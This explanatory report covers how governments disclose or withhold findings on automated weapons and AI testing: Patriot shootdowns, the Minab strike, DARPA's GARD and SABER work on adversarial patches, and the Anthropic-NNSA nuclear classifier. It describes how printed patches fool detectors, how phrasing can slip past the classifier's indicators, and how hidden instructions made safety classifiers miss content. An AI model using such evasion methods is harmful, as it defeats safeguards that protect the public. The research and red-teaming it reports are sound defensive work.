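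The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and the rules of engagement let them fire in self-defence. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

A safeguard that commanders added in response contributed to the next shootdown, according to *Patriot Wars* (2017) by John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who has worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. Commanders left the batteries in automatic mode, in which the system fires unless a person stops it, but put the launchers on standby so that nothing could fire without a second look. About a week later, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending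 only to prepare them. He either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker found no ballistic missile and locked on to the F/A-18 instead.

Ding (2024) explains in *Machine Failing* that such "ghost tracks" could appear when Patriot radars stood close together and followed the same aircraft. The ghost tracks played no part in the Tornado or F-16 incidents. Pilots already disliked flying near Patriot batteries because the radars locked on to their aircraft so often.

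### What each government released

Britain published first. On 14 May 2004 the junior defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) announced that the ministry had placed its summary of the RAF inquiry in the House of Commons Library. The six-page summary, written for non-specialists, lists eight groups of contributory factors, several of them on the British or coalition side. For example, aircrew had misleading instructions on flying without IFF, and planners had drawn up the return routes without considering where the Patriot batteries were. The summary gives five of the inquiry's 12 recommendations and three more from the head of RAF Strike Command. The full inquiry went to the American investigators but not to the public. In *Flight Lieutenant Kevin Barry Main and Flight Lieutenant David Rhys Williams killed* (2003), the Ministry of Defence says it will give no further details at the request of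 both families, so protecting secrets was not the only reason for silence.

The American summary followed in January 2005 and has only three pages of findings. The Defense Science Board's full report is classified. The board identified three shortfalls:

- Mode 4 performed very poorly. Training exercises had already shown this, and the board was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it.
- Patriot, radar aircraft and Aegis warships did not share and match their tracks well, so a battery could be "very much alone".
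- Patriot's largely automatic way of operating suited heavy missile attacks, not a sky full of friendly aircraft.

The board recommended giving operators more control. It did not explain either shootdown step by step, and it warned that there was often too little data to establish exact causes.

Each summary includes something important that the other leaves out. A reader of the British summary alone could conclude that the IFF failure was a fault in one aircraft, but the American summary shows that Mode 4 was unreliable generally. The American findings, however, are too general for a designer to work out how a returning aircraft came to appear on a screen as a missile. Neither summary gives the numerical limits that the computer used to recognise a missile, the failure rate of Mode 4, or the reason it failed.

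There were good reasons to keep these details secret. An enemy who knew the limits could build a missile that flew just outside them, or send a decoy inside them to make the battery waste interceptors. Details of Mode 4's failures might have helped an enemy aircraft pose as a friendly one, and the board's list of briefings includes one from the National Security Agency on Mode 4 security. The Army expected to replace Patriot only gradually, by about 2015, so an enemy would have had years to use the information. General findings, such as that the missile criteria were "very broad", were much less useful to an enemy.

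### What Hawley's work added

Hawley's account shows the danger was known long before the war. Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where a mistaken shot mattered less than a missed one. Hawley's team found that lower down, among ordinary aircraft, the software was too brittle to handle ambiguous situations reliably. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised against using the automatic mode. But crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, and afterwards the Army came to rely on it.

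In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning about this, based largely on existing literature on people and automation. Army developers ignored his arguments, and the laboratory did not publish a version until 2005, after the shootdowns. A technical specialist on the Army's investigating team told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in the war.

Hawley's main argument is that having a person watch the screen is not enough to keep an automated weapon under control. People are bad at staying alert through long uneventful hours and then understanding a crisis within a minute. If the crew is also poorly trained, he writes, the weapon is a "de facto fully automated system", whatever the rules require.

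After 2003 the Army added checks before firing and taught crews to question the computer's classifications, but it did not make training much longer. Crew members still moved on before they became experts. Hawley reports that similar incidents kept happening in tests of new Patriot software, especially when events departed from the script. He is not a neutral witness, since the Army had ignored his advice. But the Defense Science Board and the RAF inquiry support his main point, since both found that crews had been trained to trust the system.

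Ding puts more of the blame on how the Army bought the software. Soldiers could comment only at the end of development, when changes were expensive. Testers had found that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the Army did not correct the fault or teach operators about it. Ding relies partly on Hawley, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Ding also argues that official inquiries avoid the design process because the officers who typically staff them do not want to implicate senior procurement officials. The Pentagon's 153-page report on the USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, mentions the captain more than 70 times but never mentions RCA, which developed the ship's Aegis combat system.

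### Was the published part enough?

The designer of another automated weapon can learn general principles from the published documents, such as matching the threat criteria to the likely enemy, showing operators plainly which mode the system is in, and training them on false alarms. But the documents are not enough to calculate how safe a new design would be, because the governments withheld the rate at which friendly aircraft fail to answer an IFF query. The weight that a system should give to silence depends heavily on that rate. Suppose there are 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. If 1% of friendly aircraft fail to answer, there are 40 silent friendly aircraft for every missile, but if only 0.1% fail to answer, there are four.

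An earlier Patriot failure shows how much more designers can learn when full details are published. In 1991 a Scud killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia after a Patriot battery failed to engage it. The General Accounting Office, the audit arm of Congress, published the cause the next year. The computer counted time in tenths of a second but could not store one tenth exactly, so it lost about 0.000000095 seconds at every count. After 100 hours the clock was wrong by 0.34 seconds, long enough for a Scud to travel more than half a kilometre, so the radar searched the wrong place. Programmers still learn from this example. The disclosure carried little risk because the Army had already corrected the software, whereas Mode 4 had no quick repair in 2005.

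The Army had the test results, the exercise results and Hawley's warning before the war and did not act on them, so secrecy was probably not the main obstacle to safety. Publishing more would have helped mainly by making the problem harder to ignore. The governments could have released rough ranges for the IFF failure rate, or given the full data to designers with security clearance outside the Patriot programme, without giving an enemy the exact limits.

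### The Pentagon's test office

Independent testers can also make known faults harder to ignore. In 1983, Congress created the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) to oversee tests in which soldiers use weapons under realistic conditions. The office reports to both Congress and the Secretary of Defense, and publishes unclassified summaries. Its fiscal 2013 entry on Patriot, for example, described a user test of new software and four flight tests. Some of its earlier public reports on Patriot called for tests that included friendly aircraft, but left detailed results to a classified report.

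In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office from 94 staff to 46 (30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader). He also ended its contractor support. He wrote that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work that the law did not require and that slowed the delivery of weapons. The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year. Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, warned that the office might no longer be able to oversee critical programmes.

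The military services still run their own tests despite the cuts, but a service can find a fault and field the weapon anyway, as happened with the Patriot. The cuts also came as the Pentagon was adopting more AI, which needs retesting whenever a model or its data changes.

### AI and the strike at Minab

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 raised the same questions about AI-supported targeting. That morning at least two missiles hit a primary school in the town of Minab. Airwars (2026), which monitors civilian harm, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. US forces were using the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence and helps staff choose targets and weapons. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, Maven helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. These facts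 do not establish that AI caused the strike on the school.

Press reports most consistently found that the intelligence was out of date. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that military investigators had provisionally found the United States responsible and that old targeting data might explain the mistake. In Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, officials blamed people working from outdated intelligence. Satellite images showed that the school had gained new walls and a separate entrance, but reviewers who did not compare them with older images had little reason to doubt that the site was military. An analyst had noticed changes there years earlier, but the note did not reach the people choosing targets, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

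Accounts of the software's role differ. CNN's sources, as relayed in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, said that the targeting platform contained alerts to recheck old intelligence and that staff ignored them to save time. If so, the software gave a correct warning. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Bloomberg's sources also listed over-reliance on AI, old satellite images and staff cuts as contributing factors. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) repeats the finding about over-reliance on AI, but its headline goes well beyond that finding.

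These accounts are compatible, because software can recommend a target from an old record while also marking the record as old. But they rely largely on unnamed officials, and outsiders cannot check them. Air Force Times repeats Pentagon data, first published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. These figures help little, because they are old and measure object recognition in images, while the reported failure at Minab was an outdated record. Researchers can test commercial models on target identification, but they cannot test Maven with the military's own data and procedures.

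The Pentagon's inquiry could settle much of this. Lawmakers demanded its findings in July, as Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. In October Bloomberg reported that the inquiry had been nearly complete for months and that Hegseth's advisers wanted to hold the report until after the elections of 3 November, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). The report was still unpublished on 23 October. The delay is not unusual, since Britain took nearly 14 months to publish its Tornado summary and the Defense Science Board took 22, but holding a report until after an election would not be a security measure.

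The Pentagon could publish the age of the record, whether Maven recommended the site, whether an alert appeared and who dismissed it, while withholding intelligence sources and other targets. These facts also matter for future strikes, because US Central Command has tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). More AI verification would help if people had missed changes that software can detect, but not if they had ignored its warnings.

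## DARPA's published research on deceiving and defending military AI

The Patriot batteries that shot down friendly aircraft failed without anyone trying to deceive them, but an enemy can also make an AI system fail by changing what its sensors pick up. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds early-stage research for the Pentagon, has started two programmes on this problem. Researchers in GARD, launched in 2019, worked on public data and were free to publish. Those in SABER, announced in 2025, attack systems intended for the battlefield and need DARPA's permission to publish anything.

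### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input altered to make a model misread it. DARPA (2019) cited an altered stop sign that a self-driving car's software mistook for a 45 mph speed limit sign, although a human would have read it easily. Matt Turek, a deputy director at DARPA, said in CSIS's *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD* (2024) that a printed sticker, known as an adversarial patch, can make software overlook a tank or label it a school bus.

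The best-known defence is adversarial training, in which developers train a model on the most damaging alterations they can find. In symbols, they look for

min over θ of E[max over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y)]

- *x* is an input, such as a photograph, and *y* is its correct label.
- δ is the alteration, which must stay within a set limit, for example a maximum change to each pixel.
- f_θ is the model, and θ stands for its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.
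- *L* is the loss, which grows as the model's answer gets worse.
- *E* is the average over the training data.

For each photograph, the developers search for the alteration that raises the loss most. They then adjust the model's parameters to lower the average loss across these worst cases.

A toy model shows what this changes. It tells tanks from school buses using eleven measurements of a picture. For a tank, the outline measures 1 and ten small texture details measure 0.1 each. For a bus, these values are negative. The model adds up the measurements it uses and labels the picture a tank if the total, *s*, is above zero. For a picture of a tank, the loss is ln(1 + e^(−*s*)). An enemy can shift each measurement by up to 0.2.

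| Measurements used | Total, unaltered | Loss, unaltered | Total, attacked | Loss, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eleven | 2.0 | 0.13 | −0.2 | 0.80 |
| Outline only | 1.0 | 0.31 | 0.8 | 0.37 |

Ordinary training selects the model that uses everything in the picture, because that model has a lower loss on unaltered pictures. But the enemy can change its answer to "bus" by slightly altering many weak details at once. With adversarial training, the model selected is the one that uses only the outline, which is less confident on unaltered pictures but still classifies the attacked one correctly.

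### The GARD programme

DARPA's call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), describes adversarial training as slow and effective only against the kind of alteration used in training. A model trained to withstand faint changes across a whole picture may still fail when somebody adds a small, conspicuous sticker. DARPA wanted a theory of why models are vulnerable, defences that work against broad classes of attack, and realistic tests, all within four years.

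DARPA limited the work in ways that made it easy to publish. Teams could use only attacks that were already published, and they could not attack military systems or use military datasets. DARPA expected the projects to qualify as fundamental research and planned no limits on publication, although it kept the right to impose them on a project likely to reveal the performance of military systems.

The tests varied how much the attacker knew. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the whole model. In a black-box attack, they can only send it inputs and watch the outputs. In a blind or transfer attack, they have no access to the model at all, so they build the attack on a different model and hope it also works on the target. DARPA warned that blind attacks defeat any defence that relies only on hiding the model.

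DARPA scored a defence by how much of the lost accuracy it recovered. If *N* is the accuracy without an attack, *P* the accuracy under attack, and *M* the accuracy under attack with the new defence, the score is

(*M* − *P*)/(*N* − *P*).

A useless defence scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. For images, the target rose from 0.3 in the first phase to 0.7 in the second and 0.95 in the third.

GARD's main public products were tools. DARPA's *GARD* page credits them to researchers at Two Six Technologies, IBM, MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google. Armory, a test platform, lets anyone run the same attacks against different defences. It relies heavily on the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox for its attacks. GARD extended this software library, which DARPA (2021) said began outside the programme as a platform for academics to share work. Google contributed a self-study course in which students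 practise breaking simplified defences. Bruce Draper, then GARD's manager, defended this openness in MeriTalk by comparing it to cryptography, where letting outsiders attack a design has improved the technology.

### Printed patches in real photographs

A digital attack changes the pixels of an image file, which an enemy in the field can seldom do. In *APRICOT*, Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019) tested how well printed patches work. They designed 60 patches to make three public object detectors report objects that were not there, such as a person or a suitcase. They optimised each patch over many simulated sizes and rotations so that it would still work when photographed. Twenty volunteers then took 1,011 pictures of the printed patches in public places with their phones.

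The patches worked much less well in print. Faster R-CNN, one of the three detectors, identified the intended object 50% of the time when the team pasted patches made for it into digital images, but only 17% of the time in photographs of printed patches. The rates fell from 23% to 6% for SSD and from 39% to 3% for RetinaNet. Size also contributed to the drop, because the patches typically filled about 2% of a photograph and were larger in the digital images. But a real attacker would face the same difficulty whenever the camera was far away.

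### A GARD defence and its later record

*Segment and Complete* (Liu, Levine and colleagues, 2021), funded by GARD, describes a defence that removes patches from a picture before it reaches the detector. A small neural network marks the pixels that look like part of a patch, and a second step extends the marks to a full square. If the first marks were close enough, the square is certain to cover a square patch of an expected size. The software blacks out that area and passes the picture to the ordinary detector, which needs no retraining.

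The team tested it on 1,000 everyday photographs from COCO, a standard public dataset, with a patch of 100 by 100 pixels placed at random positions. The scores below are mean average precision, in per cent. The last column shows results under an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows the defence and designs the patch to get past it.

| Defence | No patch | Patch, attacker ignores the defence | Patch, attacker targets the defence |
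|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Adversarial training of the detector | 40.2 | 18.6 | 18.6 |
| JPEG compression | 45.6 | 37.2 | 18.0 |
| Segment and Complete | 49.0 | 45.0 | 44.0 |

JPEG compression, which blurs away fine detail and is easy to apply, lost most of its value as a defence once the attacker took it into account. Segment and Complete lost only one point in that case, so an army could use it without worrying much that the enemy had read the paper, at least judging by these attacks. Adversarial training of the whole detector gained little and reduced the score on pictures without a patch. Liu and colleagues had more success applying it to the small network that marks the patches. This raised the score under an adaptive attack from 18.7 to 40.5, and completing the square raised it to 44.0.

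By GARD's formula, the defence scores (44.0 − 14.4)/(49.0 − 14.4), or about 0.86. On xView, a public dataset of overhead images that is closer to military use, it scores about 0.77 against a patch of the same size. Both scores beat the programme's second target but miss the third. The comparison is rough because these are averages, and DARPA also wanted consistent results across inputs. On the APRICOT photographs, the defence cut successful attacks from 7.97% to 2.17%, but the test used only 138 pictures, so the number fell from 11 to 3.

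Four years later, a team at Xi'an Jiaotong University and two other Chinese universities re-tested Segment and Complete. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 published defences using 13 attacks, 11 detectors and 94,000 images. Without a defence, the detectors scored 30.7 on average at finding people who carried a patch meant to hide them. Segment and Complete raised the average to 60.9, ranking sixth among the nine defences in the main comparison, and its lowest score was 20.6. NutNet, a newer defence, averaged 76.5 and never scored below 55.8. The attacks in this comparison did not take the defences into account. In separate tests, the team found that attacks adapted to the defences could substantially bypass existing ones, although defences with complex or randomised models held up relatively well.

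The GARD defence still helps, but it isn't reliable on its own against an enemy who has studied it. Zheng and colleagues also photographed printed patches and found that defences did worst when the camera faced the patch nearly head-on, with scores 30–50% lower than at other angles. Their work also supports Draper's argument for openness, because researchers in a rival country tested a defence that the US military had paid for, published its weak points, and released a dataset that improved existing defences by about 15 points on average. Both American developers and people designing patches can use that dataset.

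AI agents may soon make such testing routine. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave language models the papers and code of published defences and asked them to write attacks. The agent that did best on Google's 24 self-study exercises broke 75% of them, but only 13% of the defences in real research code. Another model broke 21% of the real defences. Much stronger models have appeared since. Publishing code was also of limited use, because the team could get the defences to run from only 46 of the 211 suitable papers that had released it. Shared platforms such as Armory should reduce that problem if somebody maintains them.

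### From GARD to the Pentagon's test tools

In March 2024 Turek said that DARPA had passed some GARD tools to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which promotes AI across the Pentagon. According to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024), the Pentagon had asked for $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025 because the programme was ending. Turek said the tools stay open to everyone, while the CDAO can adapt its copies to military needs. The military versions can therefore differ from the public ones without outsiders knowing how.

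The CDAO also pays for its own test software, the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC). MITRE's *DoD Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) Joint AI Test Infrastructure* describes it as a suite of compatible tools for evaluating AI models. The contractor Kitware supplies two of them. NRTK tests how natural disturbances affect a model's performance, much as the fog scale did for drone detectors, and XAITK highlights the parts of an image that influenced the model's output. According to Kitware's *CDAO JATIC*, both are open source, so anyone may use and change them. Other tools look for mislabelled training data or turn results into standard reports, according to CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024). A companion platform, RAVEN, runs in a commercial cloud or on an office's own computers, so an office can test a secret model without sharing it.

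JATIC thus makes its software public, but not what military offices find with it. In one of its self-assessment questions, the CDAO asks AI projects how they communicate evaluation results "across the organization", but it does not ask there about the public. Outside researchers can still read the code to see what a test measures, and run the same test on a public model.

### SABER

DARPA started SABER because nobody knew how well these attacks work outside the laboratory. Its call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (DARPA, 2025), points out that most earlier studies gave the attacker control of the input and full access to the model. A real attacker must first gain access to the system, and a patch must work in glare and bad weather while the camera moves. DARPA therefore treats the published results as an upper limit on the damage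 such attacks can do. Bastian (2025), the programme's manager, told prospective bidders in slides of the same title that the military was using AI battlefield systems "without knowing the risks".

SABER is building a red team, a group that plays the enemy. Bastian's slides mark eight points it might attack, from the terrain that supplies training images to the feed that carries data to the running model. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, he complained that earlier work had focused too much on the model itself. The plan was for 24 months of work from November 2025, with two nine-month exercises. The red team tries to slow a self-driving ground vehicle in the first exercise and to make drones fail at reconnaissance or strike missions in the second.

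DARPA scores the red team by

1/(θ_P·*P* + θ_T·*T* + θ_C·*C*).

*P* is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. *T* and *C* are the time and cost of the attack, scaled from 0 to 1, and the three θs are weights that add up to 1. If the weights are equal and an attack halves the vehicle's speed, with *T* at 0.6 and *C* at 0.4, then *P* is 0.5 and the score is 2. DARPA wants the score in the last experiment of each exercise to be 40% higher than in the first, which in this example would be 2.8. The team could reach that without slowing the vehicle more, by cutting the sum of *T* and *C* from 1.0 to about 0.57. A rising score can therefore mean that attacks are getting quicker or cheaper, rather than that the vehicle is getting easier to stop.

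Almost everything about the plan is public, including the scoring formula and the types of sensor on each vehicle, but the findings are not. Teams must get DARPA's permission before publishing any information or results, because DARPA expected the research either not to count as fundamental research or to be likely to disclose how military systems perform. The work runs at unclassified, controlled unclassified and SECRET levels, and the guide to which facts are secret is itself controlled. Foreign organisations and individuals cannot take part, although DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) allows permanent residents of the United States a limited role, away from the classified and controlled parts.

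### Open methods and closed results

The Pentagon seems to publish general methods and keep results on particular systems secret, which is what Shevlane and Dafoe's framework implies it should do. GARD and JATIC fit this pattern well, but SABER fits it only partly, because DARPA restricts the methods as well. DARPA told bidders that it wanted "generic" attacks, meaning ones usable against a variety of systems. It also said that ways of attacking an enemy's AI drones were within scope, but that it was not interested in defence. The restrictions thus hide flaws in American weapons and also keep secret attacks that American forces might want to use.

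DARPA publishes methods tested on public data and restricts those it develops for battlefield conditions. It has good reason to do so, because a patch that reliably stops a vehicle in rain and glare is far more useful to an enemy than one that works in a laboratory. But the restriction also affects civilian developers. A company that makes rescue drones with similar cameras would benefit from knowing which attacks work in bad weather, and it will learn this from SABER only if DARPA approves a paper. DARPA expected that the teams could do a good amount of the work between exercises in unclassified settings, so some such papers should be possible.

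Keeping a model secret protects it less if an attack built on a public model also works on the secret one. Braunegg and colleagues tested whether attacks carry over between models by running every photographed patch through all three detectors. The table shows how often a detector reported an object where there was only a patch.

| Patch designed for | Tested on Faster R-CNN | Tested on SSD | Tested on RetinaNet |
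|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 43% | 15% | 34% |
| SSD | 39% | 20% | 30% |
| RetinaNet | 33% | 15% | 29% |

Patches designed for one detector disrupted the others nearly as often as patches designed for those detectors did. This result slightly overstates the attack's effectiveness, because detectors often classified square patches as kites and round ones as doughnuts, which suggests that the patches' shape caused some of the disruption. It was much harder to make a detector report a specific object chosen by the attacker when the patch was designed for a different detector. The success rate was 5% or less in five of the six pairings and 14% in the sixth, which tested SSD patches on Faster R-CNN.

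Secrecy therefore seems to protect a model better against precise deception than against crude disruption. An enemy who wants a drone's software to report a particular false target probably needs the model or a close copy, while one who wants to fill its screen with false detections may need only what is already public. All three detectors were trained on the same public photographs, which makes it easier for an attack on one to work on another. A military model trained on infrared or radar data might resist better, but if its developers started from a public model, as many do to save time, the enemy can start by developing attacks on that model. The owner of a secret model should still test it against published attacks, and JATIC and Armory make such tests easy.

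DARPA promised to share feedback with developers, so they will hear about it if SABER's red team finds that their vehicle is easy to stop. But making the vehicle more robust is outside the programme's scope, and the public may never learn whether anyone did so. Similarly, exercises had revealed a fault in Patriot's identification system before 2003, but nobody had corrected it. DARPA named the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, as an intended user of SABER's methods, but since the cuts of 2025 that office has had fewer people to follow up on the red team's findings.

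The open research cannot show how vulnerable real military systems are. GARD's tests deliberately avoided imitating any military system, so a defence that did well in them might fail on a real vehicle, and a published attack that looks frightening might be harmless in the field. An allied government or a member of Congress without access to the secret results could easily overestimate or underestimate the danger.

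DARPA could narrow the gap without revealing a weakness that an enemy could use. It could publish which broad types of system the red team had tested and, once repairs were complete, how many flaws their owners had fixed. DARPA told bidders it might provide a surrogate, a stand-in for the real system, so that they could prepare their attacks. If the surrogate contained nothing secret, the teams could publish their results on it, and outsiders would at least learn which laboratory attacks still work outdoors.

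## Government testing of commercial AI models for weapons risks

SABER's red team attacks systems built for the battlefield, but governments also test ordinary commercial models, because anybody can ask a chatbot for help with a weapon. Officials have weapons information that they are not allowed to share with companies, and companies do not want to hand their models and users' private conversations to the state. In August 2025, Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after American nuclear warheads, announced a tool they had built together under these constraints. The tool is a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, and it flags conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude that look like attempts to develop a nuclear weapon.

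### Building the nuclear classifier

A company cannot do this testing alone because it doesn't have the correct answers to check the model's against. If Claude describes part of a warhead, for example, the danger depends largely on whether the description is right. Checking it requires Restricted Data, which a company's ordinary staff may not see. A weapons scientist who told them whether Claude's description was right could be breaking the law.

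According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), the NNSA's experts began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in a top secret computing environment in April 2024. Anthropic believed that nobody had used a frontier model in such a setting before. The pilot was to run until February 2025 and include the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic does not publish the results of these tests.

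After a year of red-teaming, NNSA officials drew on their experience to write a list of nuclear risk indicators, which are signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about weapons development from a harmless one about energy, medicine or policy. They wrote the list at a classification level that allowed them to share it with Anthropic, according to the company's article *Nuclear safeguards for AI*. Anthropic's staff then used the list to build a classifier.

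To check the classifier, Anthropic and the NNSA needed conversations whose correct labels they already knew. Real conversations were private and the NNSA could not release its classified material, so Anthropic used example prompts from the NNSA to generate synthetic ones (more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*). Anthropic ran these through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked whether the scores matched the expected labels. The two sides then refined the classifier and repeated the cycle. An official who confirms that a conversation is worrying does not tell the company whether the physics in it is correct.

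### What the scores mean

In preliminary testing, the classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the benign ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were right. These figures also reveal roughly what the test set looked like. All the errors were misses, so if *p* is the share of prompts that were concerning,

1 − 0.052*p* = 0.962,

which makes *p* about 0.73. With 300 prompts, that is roughly 220 concerning ones, of which the classifier missed about 11, and 80 benign ones.

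Eighty benign prompts are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3.7% of harmless conversations would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of flagging none of the 80. In real use, harmless conversations vastly outnumber concerning ones. If one nuclear conversation in 1,000 is concerning and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the rest, then in 100,000 conversations it would catch 95 of the 100 concerning ones and flag 999 harmless ones. Only about 9% of its flags would be right. Patriot crews had the same problem because missiles were rare and friendly aircraft were common, but here a false alarm mostly wastes a reviewer's time.

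The classifier raised some false alarms. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged people who were only discussing the news. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these conversations as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know that it was running. Anthropic concluded that the classifier worked well on real traffic, but published no error rates for that traffic.

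The classifier missed 5.2% of the prompts it should have flagged, but somebody designing a weapon would need many conversations, and it would probably flag at least one. Such a person could still escape detection, because Anthropic was monitoring only part of its traffic and someone who knew the indicators could phrase every question to avoid them.

This is a good reason not to publish the indicators. Anthropic published the procedure and the main scores, and said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could build similar safeguards with the NNSA. A spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool. But outsiders cannot check the scores without the prompts. Heidy Khlaaf raised this problem about a different Anthropic system in the AI Now Institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI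 spin*. She objected that the company had given no false-positive rates and that withholding the system kept experts from validating its claims. A national laboratory that had not worked on the nuclear classifier could write new prompts and publish only the resulting error rates.

### The *Progressive* case

The law on nuclear secrets creates a further difficulty, because information can be legally secret even if it comes entirely from public sources. In 1979 Howard Morland, a freelance writer without a security clearance, worked out the basic design of the hydrogen bomb for *The Progressive*, a small left-wing magazine. He spent about six months reading, visiting weapons plants and interviewing people. The Energy Department sued to stop the article. Goodale (1979) explained in *'Born Classified'*, a column written during the case, that the government had to show only that the article contained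 Restricted Data and that the publisher had the knowledge the statute requires.

In March 1979, in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, Judge Robert Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin granted a preliminary injunction against publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb. He accepted that some of the information was public, but he found concepts in the article that he could not find elsewhere. He also gave weight to the skill needed to recognise which public facts matter and fit them together. He feared that the article would save a medium-sized country time by steering it away from dead ends, though he did not think it was a do-it-yourself guide, since a hydrogen bomb requires a large industry and many scientists. He noted that French physicists in the late 1930s overlooked that neutrons from one fission could cause further fissions, and that it took about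 a year for any nuclear physicist to notice.

Warren then compared the two mistakes he might make. If he wrongly stopped the article, he would seriously damage press freedom, but the damage would be reversible. If he wrongly allowed it, he "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He called this a "disparity of risk". His argument is incomplete because he considered how bad the worst outcome would be, but not how much an injunction would reduce its probability.

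The injunction against Howard Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb in *The Progressive* probably did little to protect the secret. Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to Senator John Glenn listing published sources that revealed it. The Energy Department classified their letter, but newspapers printed it. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who collected information on nuclear weapons as a hobby, wrote another letter explaining what he had deduced, and a newspaper printed that too. The government then gave up, the appeals court vacated the injunction, and the magazine ran the article in November, as the First Amendment Encyclopedia recounts in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*. The Argonne physicists had also complained that the government's own court filings tacitly confirmed that Morland's design was broadly right, which readers could not have learned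 from public sources.

A language model can combine public sources much faster than Morland did. Zhang and Henderson argue in *AI "Born Secret"?* that a model's answer could therefore be Restricted Data even if the model had learned only from public text. They suggest that an open model's weights might be Restricted Data too if anyone could extract the information from them. A closed model's developer can filter its answers, so perhaps only the answers would count. They also point out that the statute applies to people with "reason to believe" that the information will harm the United States, and that developers have publicly warned about this risk. A company that studied the danger could therefore be more exposed to prosecution than one that ignored it.

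Zhang and Henderson see a high chance that courts would hold a developer liable. That seems too confident, because an appeals court vacated their main precedent, a preliminary ruling on a magazine article. Their practical advice is more persuasive. They want the government to publish thresholds and tell developers how to test for this kind of knowledge, since private talks with officials may work for a few large companies but not for the many smaller ones that will reach the same capabilities later. They also doubt that restricting information will work if ordinary people can use models that reconstruct nuclear secrets, and suggest concentrating on later steps, such as control of plutonium and enriched uranium.

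The case shows that publishing a safety researcher's scores can be risky too. A paper that lists a model's answers on bomb design and marks some of them correct would confirm those answers for readers, as the government's court filings did with Morland's account.

### The national testing institutes

Two government institutes test models for a wider range of dangers, including whether they could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Britain founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025. Its American counterpart, in the Commerce Department, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) the same year, and by November 2026 was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

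Developers volunteer their models for most of this testing, often before release. Testers ask the model expert questions, give it hacking exercises and try to bypass its safeguards. If the developer also supplies a version without safeguards, testers can separately measure what the model can do and how well the safeguards work.

Government red-teamers found several weaknesses in Anthropic's classifiers, some before deployment and some after, according to the company's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*. In one type, hidden instructions caused a classifier to miss content it should have caught. Anthropic patched the weaknesses before describing them in general terms. Patching first worked because the company runs the classifiers on its own computers and could repair them for every user at once.

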